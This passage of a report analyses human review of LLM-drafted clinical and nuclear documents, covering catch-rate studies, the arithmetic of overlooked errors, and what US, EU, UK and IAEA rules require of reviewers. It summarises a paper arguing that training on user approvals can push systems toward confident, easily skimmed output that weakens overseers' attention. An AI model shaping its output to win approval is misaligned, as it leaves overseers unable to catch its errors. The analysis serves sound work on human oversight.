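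Repetition can make an omission even harder to spot. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their test notes appeared in more than one place. If a discharge summary mentions "bleeding on a blood thinner" in its first paragraph, a reader may not notice that the drug list doesn't say the ward stopped the drug. The researchers found no published figures on how often people catch such omissions.

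A second model can also miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having an LLM compare a note with the transcript. They measured how often the LLM scored a flawed note below an intact version, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed.

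### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) argues that reviewing an AI's draft can leave safety engineers worse off than working alone. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking to what the AI has already proposed. The paper is about hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could hurt someone, and its main example is a robot that cares for elderly people. Nuclear engineers do similar work.

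Siddique describes four effects and assigns each a value:

| Effect of starting from the AI's draft | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| The draft frames what counts as a hazard | 80% of possible hazards remain within view |
| Checking the draft takes effort away from searching for more | 30% of effort goes to searching |
| Engineers doubt hazards that the AI didn't list | They keep 70% of those they find |
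| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft came quickly | 60% of the time remains |

Multiplying the four values gives about 0.10, so an engineer keeps only a tenth of the normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Let *a* be the share of hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that the engineer would find alone, and *s* the product of the four values. The share that they find together is

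a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% and the engineer alone finds 85%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, which is 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone.

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. The 30% also assumes that an engineer who searches for 30% as long finds 30% as much, which is doubtful because people usually find the obvious hazards first. If the engineer found 60% as much in that time, the result would rise to 71%, still well below 85%. For review to match the engineer alone, *s* would have to be about 0.67, so each of the four effects could reduce it by no more than about 10%. Given the other assumptions, then, the warning doesn't depend on the exact values.

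It depends much more on how good the AI is. With an AI that found 90% of the hazards, the pair would find 91%, above the engineer's 85%, even if the shadow were just as strong. Siddique says the pair would break even with an AI that finds 74%, but this appears to be an error, since the paper's own formula gives about 84%. With an AI at 74%, the pair would find only 76%.

The formula also assumes that the engineer is as likely to catch a hazard the AI missed as any other hazard. An engineer who knows the plant may be especially good at finding what the AI missed, or both may overlook the same unusual fault. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* treats this overlap as the deciding question for clinicians, because a second reader makes care safer only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The formula also assumes that the engineer keeps every correct finding, and it has no term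 for hazards that the AI invented.

Siddique compares the 68% with 88% for people and the AI working separately and then combining their results. This comparison is uneven, because the 88% assumes three engineers and the 68% only one. With one engineer in both cases, the formulas give 84% and 68%. Separate work is still much better, but it takes more of the engineer's time.

The argument fits some information roles better than others. An engineer looking for the causes of a pump failure has no complete list to check the draft against, so the AI's framing can do a lot of damage. A doctor reviewing a discharge summary can find out what is missing by opening the patient's record, though the AI's framing may still keep her from opening it.

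### The tired overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They say users gradually stop paying close attention to an agent's repeated requests for approval. Because the agent rarely needs help, users also lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at the underlying work. When something unusual happens, they are badly prepared to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated plants as an irony of automation.

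Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and may train later versions of the system on it. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, this training can lead the system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make reviewers even less careful.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence on generative AI comes from programmers, chatbot users and people writing essays. The feedback loop also requires a supplier that trains its model on approvals, which a hospital can ask about. But a hospital can make a similar mistake even if the model isn't trained on them. If it counts every unedited draft as a good one, it will count many of the faulty replies sent by the doctors in Biro's study as successes.

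Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This reply is fair for software that reroutes condition reports on its own, but weaker for a tool that drafts a summary, which is much closer to a search result. For these tools, the evidence of lost attention comes mainly from the planted-error studies, most of which lasted a single session and so can't show whether doctors catch fewer errors after months of use.

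### Better models with less attentive reviewers

Patients may be safer with a better model even if reviewers do become less careful as models improve, because the number of remaining errors depends on both how many the model makes and what share reviewers miss. In an invented example, a hospital's old model gets 50 of every 1,000 drafts wrong and reviewers miss 30% of these, so 15 errors remain. The new model gets 10 wrong and reviewers, now less careful, miss 60% of them, so six errors remain.

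Even if the reviewers in this example stopped reading altogether, 10 errors would remain, which is fewer than the 15 that used to get past review. A new model will always leave fewer errors if it makes fewer per 1,000 drafts than used to get past review. A falling catch rate alone is therefore not a reason to keep a worse model.

If the model improves by less than this, the number of remaining errors can rise. If the new model got 20 drafts wrong and reviewers missed 80% of them, 16 errors would remain, one more than before. The total can also rise because the hospital produces more documents. If six errors remain per 1,000 drafts, a hospital that goes from 1,000 drafts a month to 3,000 ends up with 18 errors a month, up from 15.

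The reply fails most seriously when the errors that disappear are the harmless ones. Suppose five of the old model's 50 wrong drafts contained a severe error, such as a wrong dose, and the new model makes just as many of these:

| Per 1,000 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 30% | 60% |
| All remaining errors | 15 | 6 |
| Severe errors in the drafts | 5 | 5 |
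| Severe errors that reviewers miss | 1 | 3 |

The total has fallen by more than half, but three times as many severe errors now reach patients. The old model's 45 minor errors kept reviewers alert enough to catch four of its five severe ones. If a severe error does as much harm as 20 minor ones, total harm has nearly doubled, from the equivalent of 34 minor errors to 63.

A hospital would struggle to notice this from its ordinary records. Even if an audit found all five severe errors in 1,000 drafts and showed that reviewers had caught two, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If the hospital deliberately inserted 100 severe errors into drafts and reviewers caught 40, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%.

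## Learn what healthcare rules require of the reviewer

Healthcare rules often make someone responsible for reading a model's output, and some tools are regulated less strictly because someone reads it. Few rules require the hospital to find out whether its reviewers catch the model's errors, so a hospital that planted 100 errors to test them would be doing more than most rules require.

The rules that apply depend on where the hospital is, what the tool does and who receives the text. Suppose an LLM drafts the discharge summary for the patient with the bleeding ulcer and leaves out the plan to restart her blood thinner. A junior doctor signs the summary. The LLM also writes a plain-language letter for the patient to take home.

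### The American test for software that is not a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed from this category some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. The current version dates from 29 January and is not legally binding.

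Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

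To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. For the ulcer patient, the software might show the day-three note and warn that it found no result for the blood test.

The criterion is about what the software enables a doctor to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but the hospital doesn't have to show that its doctors ever open the day-three note.

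FDA considers automation bias stronger in urgent situations, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision is time-critical. A doctor with nine routine drafts waiting may have as little time as a doctor in an emergency, but FDA's guidance doesn't address that kind of pressure.

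A tool that drafts discharge summaries probably isn't a device. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. One of its examples is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for a professional preparing these papers. The tool still has to meet the other criteria.

None of FDA's examples is an ambient scribe. A scribe that only writes down what people said is probably not a device either, because it makes no recommendation and the same part of the law separately excludes administrative software and some electronic patient records. An added feature can change that. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and alerts staff when a patient is getting worse. A handover tool with such an alert would need much closer legal scrutiny than one that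 only summarises the day's notes.

A small difference in what radiology software does can change whether FDA intends to enforce device requirements. Software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with one specific diagnosis. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for this software if only that diagnosis is clinically appropriate, a professional finalises the draft and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also analyses the image, FDA intends to regulate it as a device.

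The patient's letter is harder to classify, because the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. If the doctor checks the letter and gives it to the patient, the hospital can argue that the doctor is the user. That argument is much weaker if the software sends the letter directly.

### Two state laws that depend on review

California's AB 3030 covers messages about a patient's health that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices generate with AI, but not messages about appointments and bills. According to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, an unofficial copy of the law, each covered message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person.

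The requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed this exemption among the recent amendments. The law doesn't define a review or require a record of one, and the reviewer doesn't have to know the patient. The doctors in Biro's study who sent faulty drafts unedited could presumably have claimed the exemption if they had read them.

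The law doesn't require review either. A California hospital could send the ulcer patient her letter without anyone reading it, provided it included the notice and contact instructions. If a doctor skims the letter and misses the omission, the hospital can leave out the notice, and the patient doesn't get a warning that might have led her to ask about her blood thinner. The exemption protects patients only if review catches most of the errors that matter. The discharge summary goes to another doctor, so AB 3030 doesn't cover it.

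Texas takes a different approach to disclosure. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a treatment based on the patient's record, if they review all records created with AI. They must also tell their patients that they use AI, even after reviewing the records. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the insurer TMLT, describes a second Texas law, HB 149, that also requires providers to inform patients about AI.

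Texas's SB 1188 may not cover the draft discharge summary, because the software only reports what the ward decided. The bill was broader when it was introduced. It applied to AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to ensure that the information was accurate. The final law covers only diagnostic purposes and requires a review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. An amendment replaced the explicit reference to accuracy with those standards. Doctors still have good reason to check for accuracy, but SB 1188 itself doesn't specify how closely they have to compare a draft with its source.

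The state can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and $25,000 for each one committed knowingly. A practitioner who breaks the law three or more times can also lose their licence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets much stricter requirements for human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

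Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if those logs are under its control.

A doctor with 60 seconds per summary and no access to the ward notes could hardly provide effective oversight, so these articles would give the doctor a strong case for more time. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

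Many hospital text tools will probably not be high-risk. A tool can become high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only transcribes is unlikely to qualify. A discharge summary tool is harder to classify, and much depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it.

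The Act also lists triage of emergency patients among its high-risk uses. That could cover a tool that reads patients' messages and decides who needs emergency care first, but software that files letters isn't on the list.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

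### Ambient scribes in the NHS

NHS England's detailed guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026), makes the person who uses an AI scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. That person must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before filing the notes. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation too.

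NHS England also expects organisations to use policies, training and, where needed, audits to make sure that staff check thoroughly. It recommends ending each letter with a line saying that a scribe helped write it and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

After sign-off, the hospital may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting them protects the patient's privacy but can leave an auditor with nothing to compare the note against. A hospital that wants to know how many errors its reviewers miss should use this exception to keep a sample of recordings.

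NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* listed automation bias as a risk in its second version. It told organisations to audit clinical documents and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also said that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise would likely be a medical device.

The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), then published a different interpretation on 29 July 2026. Under this interpretation, a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review (MHRA, 2026). A scribe that supports diagnosis or treatment, or that takes actions such as placing orders without a clinician's review, is still a device. The agency said the law had not changed. NHS England published a third version of its guidance the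 same day, and the law firm Mills & Reeve describes it as aligned with the agency's interpretation.

The industry body techUK welcomed the change. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), it called the earlier classification a cautious, interim position and argued that regulation should be proportionate to risk. That argument is fair for a tool whose mistakes a doctor can easily spot, but weaker for one that leaves things out.

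Human review is now part of the reason most scribes are exempt from medical device regulation, and the exemption leaves the reviewer with less support. The manufacturer of a medical device must by law monitor it after sale. Without that duty, hospitals have to find more of the errors themselves or write the monitoring into their contracts. NHS trusts can still require device status when they buy a scribe. A month after the announcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England had found such errors. None of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a device.

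All of this guidance is about scribes. It doesn't directly cover software that drafts a discharge summary from written notes, although a hospital could sensibly adopt the same review rules.

### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. In its announcement, CHAI (2025) says that hospitals should have policies for validating AI tools locally, using them appropriately and monitoring them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements of the guidance, including continuous quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events.

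Local validation could catch problems that a national test would miss, such as a model misreading "MS" on a ward that uses it to mean magnesium sulphate. But hospitals can interpret the guidance flexibly, and *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, confirms that the guidance is not binding. The Joint Commission planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

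### One discharge summary under each rule

The table applies the rules to the ulcer patient's summary. A hospital would follow only those for its own country or state.

| Rule | Covers the draft summary? | Who reviews | What the review consists of | Record or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's device test | Yes, but the tool is probably not a device | A health professional | The software must make the basis reviewable; FDA sets no procedure for the reviewer | No record of each review |
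| California's AB 3030 | No, only the patient's letter | Any licensed or certified health professional | Reading and reviewing, without a definition | A notice to the patient if nobody reviews |
| Texas's SB 1188 | Only if the AI serves a diagnostic purpose | The practitioner who uses the AI | A review that meets the medical board's record standards | Disclosure to patients |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only if the tool is high-risk | Trained people with authority to override it | Effective oversight, with awareness of automation bias | Logs for at least six months |
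| NHS England's scribe guidance | Not directly | The person who uses the scribe | A check of every output, with enough time to do it properly | A line in the letter, as good practice |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Yes, if the hospital adopts it | The hospital decides | Local validation and monitoring of the tool | The hospital decides |

If the doctor reads the summary and the letter in 40 seconds, notices nothing wrong and approves both, California law probably allows the letter to be sent without an AI notice. The FDA's test concerns the supplier's product, so a careless review doesn't by itself make the software a device.

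If the hospital applied NHS England's rules, the doctor would have failed to correct an inaccurate record, and the hospital would have to ask whether 40 seconds was enough. An audit might then reveal that other doctors were overlooking the same kind of omission. The Joint Commission's monitoring could too, but only in hospitals that choose to do it.

The two state laws, FDA's guidance and Article 14 do not set a minimum catch rate for reviewers. Researchers often don't set one either. Of the 78 healthcare studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed, 44 specified human oversight, but only nine described any monitoring after the tool went into use.

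### Who is answerable for a signed mistake

If the patient has a stroke because nobody restarted her blood thinner, the doctor who signed is one person who may have to answer for the mistake, but the signature doesn't determine who should compensate her.

NHS England holds users of AI scribes accountable for accuracy. But in the second version of its adoption guidance, it warned that NHS organisations may be liable for claims because they can't delegate their duty of care to a supplier. A hospital can use its contract to recover money from the supplier, but may have to pay if the supplier doesn't have enough insurance. NHS England called liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted" and said there was little case law.

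The two American state laws also leave open how to divide compensation among the doctor, the hospital and the supplier. California enforces AB 3030 through its licensing authorities and medical boards, and Texas can impose fines or take away licences. In an ordinary negligence case, the dispute would largely be about whether the doctor took reasonable care. A lawyer for the patient could argue that a careful doctor would have opened the day-three note. The doctor could reply that the hospital had scheduled 20 reviews an hour and that the software gave no warning of a gap.

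Voluntary guidance might influence such a case, because a lawyer can use it to argue what a careful hospital would have done. A court could still disagree, so following the guidance might not protect a hospital.

A 2025 case from London shows why the last person to handle a document may not be the only one at fault. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, from the newsletter rationals, describes a healthy man who was invited to diabetic eye screening. An AI tool had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable angina and invented a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a list of drugs and a hospital on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A staff member had noticed problems with the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse spotted the false entry at a blood test the day after the invitation arrived.

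An NHS representative called this "a one-off case of human error". Saving the wrong version was a human error, but the software had invented the diagnosis, and the practice's procedure let the uncorrected version enter the record. The newsletter is a secondhand account and doesn't report a legal ruling on who was responsible.

In the ulcer patient's case, the records the hospital kept may matter as much as the law. If it kept only the signed summary, it may be impossible to tell whether the model omitted the plan to restart the drug or the doctor deleted it by mistake. The original draft and the doctor's edits would help to answer that, and a log of which notes the doctor opened could show that the doctor never opened the day-three note.

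## Learn what nuclear rules require of the reviewer

American nuclear plants already have to follow rules about how they check documents. The quality-assurance rules date from 1970 and the rule on accurate information from 1987. Neither mentions AI or makes an exception for a draft that a model wrote.

### Appendix B and the second engineer

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* contains 18 quality-assurance criteria for nuclear power plants. They apply to every activity that affects the safety functions of a plant's equipment, including design, purchasing, maintenance and repair, but not to unrelated work such as repairing the car park. A standby feedwater pump has a safety function, so the criteria apply to much of the paperwork that leads to its repair.

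Criterion III requires plants to verify their designs, for example by reviewing them, repeating a calculation with a different method or running tests. The people who verify a design must not be the ones who produced it, but they can work for the same organisation.

The same criterion requires plants to make sure design requirements are carried over correctly into specifications, drawings, procedures and instructions. Plants use LLMs for this kind of copying and rewording. The requirement is meant to prevent mistakes like the one GPT-4o made in INL's test, when it nearly doubled the containment leak limit.

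Several other criteria also affect how a plant can use an LLM:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it means for an LLM's draft |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | A plant can delegate quality-assurance work but remains responsible for it | The plant can't hand this responsibility to the software supplier |
| VI. Document control | Authorised staff review instructions, procedures and drawings and approve their release | Someone with authority has to approve a drafted procedure, but the criterion doesn't say it must be someone other than the author |
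| VII. Purchased services | The plant checks that suppliers meet its requirements and reassesses them at intervals | If this covers the LLM, the plant needs to know when the supplier changes the model |
| XVII. Records | The plant keeps the results of reviews and related data, such as staff qualifications | The plant must record the review, but the criterion doesn't mention the model's original draft |
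| XVIII. Audits | Trained people with no direct responsibility for an area audit it | The committee that uses screening software can't be its only auditor |

### Is the engineer who edits the draft its author?

Suppose the plant wants a different type of seal for the feedwater pump, and an engineer has an LLM draft the design calculation. She corrects two numbers, rewrites a paragraph and signs it. A second engineer still has to verify the calculation if she counts as the designer, but not if the model does, because she is then a different individual and has already provided the independent check.

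Appendix B doesn't directly address whether the engineer is the author or the checker, but its wording favours treating her as the author. It assigns duties to people and organisations and requires records of their qualifications, and an LLM can't hold a duty or a qualification. The engineer also chose which documents to give the model and which of its statements to keep, so she made design decisions even if she typed very little. If she were only the checker, nobody would be answerable as the design's author.

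A plant that keeps paying for a second engineer can still save time by using an LLM. Suppose a calculation normally takes ten hours to write and four to verify, and the LLM halves the writing time. The total falls from 14 hours to nine. Dropping the second engineer would reduce it to five, but the plant would lose the only reader who had no part in producing the document.

The second engineer can also meet the wording of the rule without providing much protection. Criterion III requires a different person, but that person could read only the finished draft, or ask the same LLM whether the calculation is right. *Configuration Management* (2003), a US Department of Energy standard for the department's own facilities, is more specific and requires the verifier to confirm that the design inputs are correct and that the calculations are complete. To check the inputs, the verifier has to open the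 source documents, where they would see that the leak limit was wrong.

Many plant documents, such as instructions for replacing the old seal with an identical one, aren't designs. If a planner has an LLM write these instructions, criterion VI requires authorised staff to review and approve them. It doesn't explicitly require a second person, so the plant's own procedures might let the planner who edits the draft also approve it.

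### When software overlooks a problem

Criterion XVI requires plants to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause, prevent recurrence and report the condition to management.

The criterion doesn't require a person to read every condition report, so it seems to allow screening software. But the plant is still responsible for problems the software misses. If a model labels the oil leak as routine and nobody looks at the pump for six weeks, the plant has not corrected the problem promptly.

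A model that keeps making the same mistake could be a condition adverse to quality, since the criterion's examples include deficiencies and deviations. If the plant judged the mistake significant, it would have to find the cause. A human screener might repeat a mistake because of poor training or a vague procedure, but engineers may find that the phrase "minor drip" leads an LLM to the wrong label and be unable to explain why. They could still change the instruction and test it on old reports that contain the phrase.

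### Complete and accurate information

The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires that the information a plant or licence applicant sends the NRC, and the records that the regulations require it to keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

This is stricter than most of the healthcare rules. Reading and reviewing a message is enough for California's exemption from AI notices, but section 50.9 requires the information to be accurate. A submission that gives nearly twice the correct leak limit is inaccurate even if engineers signed it. An applicant that submitted something like the 208-page chapter Gordian produced in a day would be responsible for the accuracy of all of it.

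The word "complete" is especially important because LLMs often leave things out. A safety chapter that never mentions the reactor protection system could hardly be complete, even if every statement in it were true. The section doesn't define "material", but a spelling mistake presumably isn't material, while a wrong test limit for the containment building very likely is.

Plants must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it. This duty covers only information they have identified, so a plant whose reviewers overlook a serious problem doesn't violate it, although the plant may still violate criterion XVI or the requirement to keep accurate records.

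### Changes that the regulator doesn't see first

Section 50.59 determines when a plant needs the NRC's approval before it makes a change or runs a test. This depends partly on whether the change would cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains.

Suppose an LLM drafts this evaluation for the new pump seal and omits that the material softens at the temperatures the pump room could reach in an accident. If the engineer doesn't notice, the plant may wrongly conclude that it can go ahead. An NRC inspector might find the mistake later, but the NRC won't have reviewed the change beforehand, so the plant's own review is the last chance to catch the error before the seal goes in.

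The section can also affect the choice of software. A plant may currently need a licence amendment to replace an analytical method described in its safety analysis report, even if the new method is better. An LLM that searches old procedures probably doesn't replace such a method, but an LLM that takes over a calculation from the safety analysis might.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening section 50.59. Plants could use numerical estimates of accident risk to show that a change doesn't need approval. They could also change some analytical methods without getting each change approved, if the NRC had approved their programme for testing methods and measuring their uncertainty.

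The proposal also includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) says Appendix T would match quality-assurance requirements to the importance of the equipment and remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Neither Nuclear News nor Power Magazine reports whether it would keep the requirement for a separate design verifier, and dropping that requirement would greatly affect LLM drafts.

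None of the 17 provisions Nuclear News lists is specifically about AI. But if plants can approve more changes themselves, more will depend on whether their engineers catch errors in a draft evaluation.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC found that some design changes it had to approve while two reactors were being built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia may not have been important to safety. Spending less time on such changes could leave reviewers more time for serious ones. But the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warned that reform must not weaken public confidence in the NRC's independent, expert oversight.

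The proposal isn't binding. The public comment period closed on 31 August, and Nieh said in July that the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Guidance from regulators and the IAEA

Three recent publications deal directly with AI in nuclear work, but all of them are guidance and none is binding on plants.

The first is a joint paper that the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published in 2024. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, summarises it. The regulators discussed how to apply existing engineering principles to AI, how people and organisations affect its use, how to manage a system over its whole life and how to document its safety. They wanted to encourage useful applications and clarify the difficulties.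 The paper sets out principles but does not change any country's law, so an American plant must still use Appendix B to decide who verifies a draft.

The second came from an exercise in which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency used mock safety cases to explore how they might regulate two AI applications. The regulators recommended introducing AI in stages and comparing its benefits with those of existing technology. This comparison would be useful for screening condition reports, since older classifiers can also screen them.

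The third is the IAEA report itself, NR-T-1.26. Its recommendations are expert opinions, not a consensus of the agency's member states. It describes regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work as "nascent" and leaves safety and security to a separate publication.

The IAEA's most useful advice about review is to judge the person and the software together. It says a reviewer who is meant to be a backstop isn't serving as one if they accept every recommendation. A plant that follows this advice would have to test how well its engineers correct the model's mistakes, as well as testing the model itself.

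The report also recommends deciding before development how much oversight a system needs. Reviewers should be trained to know what to monitor, when to step in and what to do next. This would rule out giving the screening committee a list of AI labels and simply telling it to monitor them.

The IAEA suggests that a plant could first run a system alongside the normal process, then let it act under supervision, and eventually let it work alone. Before each step, the plant would need to specify how it will measure whether the system performs well enough. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but a year of accepted labels would be poor evidence of performance if the committee never checked them closely. The plant would have to compare a sample of the labels with independent judgements to know whether the system was ready for less supervision.

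### The NRC as a second reviewer

NRC staff examine a company's application for a reactor licence after the company's own engineers have reviewed it. If the staff have enough time and expertise, they may catch an error that the engineers missed.

In August 2025, the NRC launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents to answer staff questions, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Its developers built in background on the agency's mission and principles of good regulation so that employees don't have to type it each time. Its use is optional, and the NRC says it does not replace experts. The agency has also tested other models from OpenAI and Google, using only public data.

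FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported in September 2026 that the NRC's new AI strategy was due within months. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said the agency was exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections. She wants staff to learn how to validate and challenge a model's output, and when human judgement must prevail. She said that when a plant or applicant uses AI, the NRC needs to understand what the system does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail.

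That takes experienced people, and the NRC is losing them. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, more staff than normal are leaving, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A new reviewer can check that a chapter contains every required heading, but it may take someone who has reviewed gas-cooled reactors to notice that a listed system belongs to another type of reactor.

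The remaining staff also have less time. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, required the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for decisions on licences to build and operate new reactors, and 12 months for continued operation of existing ones (Power Magazine, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). The NRC has since completed one review of the second kind, for the Robinson plant, in less than 12 months. It can therefore meet the shorter limit for at least some existing plants, but this doesn't show whether a faster review finds as many errors.

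An invented example shows how these changes add up. Ten reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year on an application have 22,500 hours in 18 months. If the application is 10,000 pages long, they have 2 hours and 15 minutes per page. If two of them leave and LLMs make it easy for the applicant to submit 15,000 pages, the time falls to 1 hour and 12 minutes per page. SimplifAI may save them enough search time to make up for this, but the NRC would have to measure whether it does.

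Public hearings also give outsiders a chance to find errors, and they too are getting faster. A new rule usually allows 18 months for the most complex cases and applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings will no longer wait for NRC staff to finish their technical review, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports. A group that challenges an application may therefore have to make its case without the staff's final findings. The NRC says its duty to evaluate safety independently hasn't changed.

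The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) also reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, another group that reviews safety questions. The outlet is small and mentions the change only briefly, so this is weak evidence of how much review will be lost.

### The same mistake on both sides

A second review is worth much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. This could happen if the applicant and the NRC use the same model, or models trained on similar text.

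Suppose an applicant's engineers miss a mistake like the boric acid system that a model added to INL's draft, and an NRC reviewer asks a similar model whether the chapter looks right. The second model may accept the mistake for the same reason the first model made it. The reviewer would then find the same mistake in two sources that seem separate.

Using different models may not be enough if both search the same documents. SimplifAI bases its answers on NRC documents, and Atomic Canyon trained its search models on public NRC documents. If an important report on gas-cooled reactors is missing from that collection, neither side's search will find it.

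This risk follows from how the models work, but no one has documented such a failure at the NRC. If staff use SimplifAI only to find a regulation and then do the technical review themselves, a shared model would do little harm. Models also differ in what they leave out, as INL's comparison showed. How much protection the second review adds depends on how often both reviews miss the same error, which would have to be measured.

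The NRC's clearest recent statement on independence concerns reactor data, not language models. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data and analyses from reactor demonstrations by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule could bypass independent oversight. The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop.

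The new rule could create more work like Gordian's, which converted a Department of Energy analysis into an NRC application. Applicants must identify differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. An LLM could easily omit one of these differences because its source documents may describe only the demonstration reactor.

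The NRC's promise means that its staff will evaluate the application and make their own decision. Carusone also said that AI must not compromise the independence of the agency's decisions. But staff can be legally independent of an applicant and still miss the same omission the applicant missed, because both used similar models. To reduce that risk, the NRC could ask applicants which models they used for each chapter and have its staff check the most important facts against the original documents without an LLM.

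## Decide what stays with people and what needs review

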